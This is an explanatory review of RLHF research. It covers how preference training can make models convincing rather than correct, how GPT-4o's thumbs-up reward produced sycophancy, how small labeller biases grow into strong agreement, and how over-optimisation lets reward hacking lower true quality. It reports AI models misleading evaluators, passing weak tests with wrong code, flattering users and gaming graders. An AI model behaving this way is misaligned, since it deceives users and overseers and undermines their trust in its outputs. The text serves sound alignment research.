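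Sky TG24's *Robot, aiutati che l’AI ci aiuta* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, in which an AI system helped people teach robots complex tasks.

Training people to fit an algorithm's assumptions can backfire if the assumptions are wrong. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught labellers to follow one of two rules for comparing clips. The first rule favours the clip that earns more reward, and the second favours the clip whose decisions are closer to the best possible. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended rule better. Reward functions learned from people taught the second rule led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from untrained people, but those learned from people taught the first rule did comparatively badly.

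### Counting the human cost

Papers often measure human input by the quantity their method reduces, such as the number of labels or the share of steps under human control. A fair report would cover all the work people did.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Hours of input | Time spent labelling, comparing, demonstrating and correcting, including skipped queries and discarded attempts |
| Monitoring | Time spent watching in case the learner needs help |
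| Resets | Time spent putting objects back and fixing faults |
| Preparation | Time spent training teachers, writing rules and labelling data for success detectors |
| Expertise | What the teachers knew about the task, and whether they had designed the method |
| Number of teachers | How many there were, with results for each |

Monitoring can take more human time than everything else. *ROVE*'s method requires both a supervisor and an operator. Suppose they train a humanoid robot for three hours, and the operator controls it for 20 minutes. A paper could accurately report that people controlled the robot for 11 percent of the time, but the two people spent a combined six hours on it. If a new method halves the takeovers and adds an hour of training, the reported human share falls while the total human time rises to eight hours.

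Results for each teacher matter because people differ so much. One of Zhang and colleagues' two operators was far less consistent than the other, and a study with only one operator could have picked either. Teachers also differ in expertise. COACH's two-minute training times came from one of its designers, and a customer might need much longer.

Researchers can still use simulated teachers for most early experiments, such as comparing settings over hundreds of runs. But before claiming that a method saves human time, they should repeat the main comparison with several people who did not design the method, and time them.

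## Whether human feedback brings models closer to human judgement

People usually like a model's outputs more after it has trained on human feedback. Whether the model has also come closer to human judgement depends on whose judgement counts, and there are four main candidates.

| Whose judgement | How to measure agreement with it |
|---|---|
| The people who gave the feedback | They compare the trained model's outputs with another model's |
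| Other people | People who supplied no training data make the same comparisons |
| Experts | Specialists judge outputs in their own field |
| People who have checked carefully | Researchers compare outputs with answers that people reached with enough time and evidence |

Training on human feedback can make a model agree more with its labellers but less with experts. For example, labellers who have one minute to choose between two answers about a medicine may pick the more confidently worded one, even though it gives the wrong dose. A model trained on such choices will agree more with the labellers and less with a pharmacist.

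Human feedback can fail to bring a model closer to human judgement for two reasons. The reward model may mispredict what people would choose, and people may choose differently from how they would after checking. New comparisons can improve the reward model's predictions, but they won't improve people's choices unless the labellers check more carefully than before.

### What InstructGPT's tests measured

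OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT mostly measured the first two kinds of agreement. Contractors who had produced none of its training data preferred InstructGPT. They came from the same suppliers as the training labellers but had not taken the screening test those labellers had passed.

Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 percent of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had trained on. Training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and the new contractors agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time. A reward model therefore predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller would have.

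InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from the prompt (21 percent of responses, compared with 41 percent). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to lead models into repeating common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Labellers had preferred this version to a model over 100 times larger, so their preference was not a reliable guide to its truthfulness.

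GPT-3 was also a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The largest InstructGPT model won 85 percent of comparisons against it, but only 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. Part of the original gain therefore came from InstructGPT responding to prompts as instructions.

### Learning to convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether feedback training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

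In the reading task, the model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answers were right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for the problem, 34 on average.

The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, with rewards meant to imitate human ratings. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model, trained on comparisons by users of the Chatbot Arena website, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, having observed that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

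35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made people more likely to approve of the models' answers. The last two columns show percentages before and after training.

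| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Human judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they were not being lazy. But a typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. After training, the evidence the model invented was more believable, and the model contradicted itself less.

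The model's programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. A program like this would have only about a 2 percent chance of passing three tests drawn at random from the full set. The evaluator's tests were probably simple, like those that training had rewarded the model for passing.

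As a check, the researchers also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from imitating human ratings, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result came from bugs. They found that the code for the reading task cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. By their estimate, the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 87 percent of cases. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded, which left the model little else to learn.

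The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model after giving both models the full passage. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent. This is better evidence of improvement than the InstructGPT comparisons, because a reward model trained on human preferences made the answers more correct, not just preferred more often.

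The cause of the original failure is less clear than Chandna and colleagues suggest. They attribute it entirely to the missing text, but when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference.

In their reply, which appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that many companies cut long texts during training. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents either. This reasonably describes some labelling work, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should be unable to read the passage.

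Nobody has repeated the human part of the study, so its measurements are known to hold only for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is harder to dismiss. The code cut off about a third of the problems, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

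### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Chandna and colleagues accept that companies can accidentally train models to mislead people, and say this has already happened with user feedback. Unlike labellers, who have instructions to follow, users may click a thumbs-up button simply because they are pleased.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

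OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not estimate how much of the effect came from the clicks.

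Before release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

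The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people like flattery, a model that learns from their clicks to flatter them will also do well when they try it. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their unease was informative.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret following bad advice, but it will help less if they never discover the advice was bad.

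### How a small bias grows

According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference comparisons that Anthropic had collected and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn labellers' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency for the model to agree. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and labellers prefer agreement to correction in 62 of 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives agreement a reward about 0.5 higher than correction.

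With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training then multiplies the probability of a response with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.25, agreement becomes $e^{0.5/0.25} \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to correction:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.4}{0.3 \times 7.4 + 0.7} \approx 0.76$$

The model now agrees with the false belief 76 percent of the time, although labellers preferred agreement only 62 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.125, it agrees 96 percent of the time.

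The effect is much smaller if the original model is confident about the facts. When $\beta$ is 0.25, a model that agreed 1 percent of the time would agree about 7 percent of the time. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the original model was undecided.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the bias and returns the model to 30 percent. They derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing, to change the rest of the training as little as possible. The developer still has to recognise when an answer supports a false belief, which is difficult on questions where labellers are also likely to be wrong.

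### Sycophancy in newer models

Flattery appears to be common in widely used chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and found that they approved of users' actions far more often than people did. *Science* published a later version in March 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, people approved of the user's behaviour 39 percent of the time, and the models' approval rate was on average 49 percentage points higher.

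One of the tests compared the models with other people's judgement, using about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. On every post, most commenters thought the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. Reddit commenters are not a representative sample and may be harsher than most people, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to that alone.

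The study also found, in experiments with 2,405 people, that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. But they trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on these participants' ratings would therefore have rewarded the behaviour that made their judgement worse.

Hall and Hart found a similar conflict in an experiment that Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more, but those who talked to the challenging one explained their thinking at greater length and felt they had learned more. The model with no special instructions had much the same effects as the agreeing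 one. The learning was self-reported, so the experiment does not show that being challenged improved anyone's decisions.

None of these studies isolates the effect of human feedback, because the companies trained their models in several ways. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer by comparing a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose above 80 percent. In a test about products for sale, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

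### Over-optimisation

Even if labellers never made a mistake, a reward model would only approximate their judgement, and training a policy too hard against it can make the policy worse. In this form of reward hacking, called over-optimisation, the true quality of the outputs rises and then falls while the predicted reward keeps rising.

A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how the curve arises. A model can give three responses to a prompt:

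| Response | Original probability | True quality | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bad but overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly, so it looks reliable on almost everything the original model writes. Its one serious error concerns a response that people would rarely have seen. Training with a weaker and weaker KL penalty gives these averages:

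| Strength of penalty, $\beta$ | Probability of the bad response | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.74 | 0.56 |

At first the policy mainly replaces the mediocre response with the good one. Once that change can add little more reward, most of the remaining increase comes from giving the overrated response more often.

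*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Tracking it with people would have required too many labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained and checked smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

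They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the small reward model picks its favourite. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The judge's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ describes how useful the reward model is at first and $b$ how quickly its errors take over. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each method.

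If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2 and returns to 0 when $d$ is 4. The KL divergence for this method is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 150 responses and the return to 0 at about 24 million. Best-of-$n$ therefore loses its benefit only after a very large search. The researchers fitted their formula to data with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

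The fall in quality requires errors that become more common among the responses training favours, like the overrated one in the example. Random errors alone cannot explain it. If a reward model's errors were purely random and had the same spread as true quality, half of each gain in predicted reward would be real, so quality would rise more slowly than the prediction but never drop.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but it did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner.

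The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the true score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Findings since 2022

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that performance can start to fall before the model has gone through its training data once.

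Written scoring criteria can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer medical questions using rewards based on such criteria, and tested it on a separate, harder set of questions. Its score on those questions peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while the score it was training on kept rising to 72 percent.

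But an imperfect reward model does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks the responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one is safe. The effect of a reward model's errors depends on whether they favour responses that training can reach.

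Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the average gain in true quality from $M$ comparisons is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among responses, and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Extra data therefore doesn't help when $K$ is small, and letting the policy move further when there is too little data doesn't help either and risks over-optimisation.

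If $p$ is 0.1 and $K$ is large enough not to matter, 1,000 comparisons can improve quality by at most 3.3 times its spread, and a million by at most 4.9 times. A thousand times as much data raises the limit by only about half. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results, though a large reward model was again used in place of people. The theory also assumes that researchers choose which pairs to compare without knowing how good the responses are, so it does not cover methods that keep comparing new responses from an improving policy.

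### Whose judgement the model learns

All of these calculations treat human judgement as a single score for each response, but InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another in only 72.6 percent of their comparisons. If either response was equally likely to win, that corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45, well below the roughly 0.8 that Google's ad-safety experts reached on a narrower question.

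An agreement rate cannot show why people disagree. If everyone has the same preferences but people carelessly pick the response they like less 16 percent of the time, two people will agree about 73 percent of the time. They will agree equally often if nobody is careless but 84 percent of people prefer one response and 16 percent the other. Averaging removes mistakes in the first case but a minority's opinion in the second. To tell the two apart, researchers can show the same pair to the same people again, since careless choices will often change and real preferences mostly won't.

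Training can shrink a minority's influence even further than a vote would. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a direct answer and 40 percent a gentle one, and the original model gives each half the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives the direct answer a reward about 0.4 higher. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the trained model gives the direct answer 98 percent of the time. The calculation is the same as for sycophancy, except that neither group is wrong here.

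Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If 60 percent of people slightly prefer a response with a joke and 40 percent find the joke deeply offensive, the response with the joke still gets the higher reward.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligned the model with a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general. The labellers were contractors who had to guess what prompt writers wanted, and over 96 percent of the data was in English. The reward models did well with unfamiliar labellers, but all five groups came from the same small team, so the concern remains. Comparing labellers from different countries or religions might have shown much larger differences.

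To preserve such differences, developers have to record who made each choice before averaging. They can then train a separate reward model for each group, or one model that takes the group as an input. Separate models require more data. If ten groups share 20,000 comparisons equally, each has only 2,000, about the number at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to do better than chance. A shared model can learn from everyone's comparisons where preferences are common, as with correct spelling, and use the group only where opinions differ.

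The developer must still decide how to use the different groups' scores. A chatbot could adopt the style each user prefers, but a shared default needs a rule for settling conflicts. Choosing the response with the highest average score favours large groups. Choosing the response that scores best with its least satisfied group protects small groups, but can produce bland answers that nobody likes much.

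After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It planned to offer several personalities and was exploring ways to collect broader, "democratic" feedback on the default. However, OpenAI also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. A personalised system that learns whether someone likes short answers can also learn which false beliefs they like to have confirmed. Developers can reduce this risk by letting users' preferences affect tone and length but not factual claims.

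### What helps with which problem

Better raters address the second gap, between what people choose and what they would choose after checking. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on answers that people had decided on without a time limit improved accuracy. Such labels take much longer to produce, so developers may have to reserve them for testing and for subjects where quick judgements are most often wrong.

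Expert opinions also have to affect decisions. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with an update to GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block releases over poor behaviour even when user trials look good.

Critique tools help ordinary raters check more in the same time. A second model might point out flaws in an answer, find the relevant paragraph in a long passage or write extra tests for a program. Wider testing would probably have exposed the program that failed nearly three quarters of the full test set. But Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tried these tools on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here. They also tested a method for finding signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write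 flawed code, but hardly better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models.

Tests become less reliable if models can recognise them. Christiano warned in a November 2026 lecture that models are learning to game their grading by adjusting to what they predict an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Written principles give human raters and AI judges a standard other than what pleases them. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling chatbots not to simply agree reduced the number of replies that supported delusions by 73.8 percent. But OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and nobody had turned that principle into a test that could stop a release.

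Collecting new feedback during training addresses the first gap, between the reward model and the people it imitates. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent was trained without such feedback. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper's method updates the reward model during training using the policy's internal activity, which differs between normal responses and those that exploit the reward.

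Fresh feedback corrects a policy only if people dislike what it has learned to do. If a policy learned to apologize constantly, raters would soon tire of the apologies and mark them down. But many users liked GPT-4o's flattery, so more feedback from them would have strengthened it.
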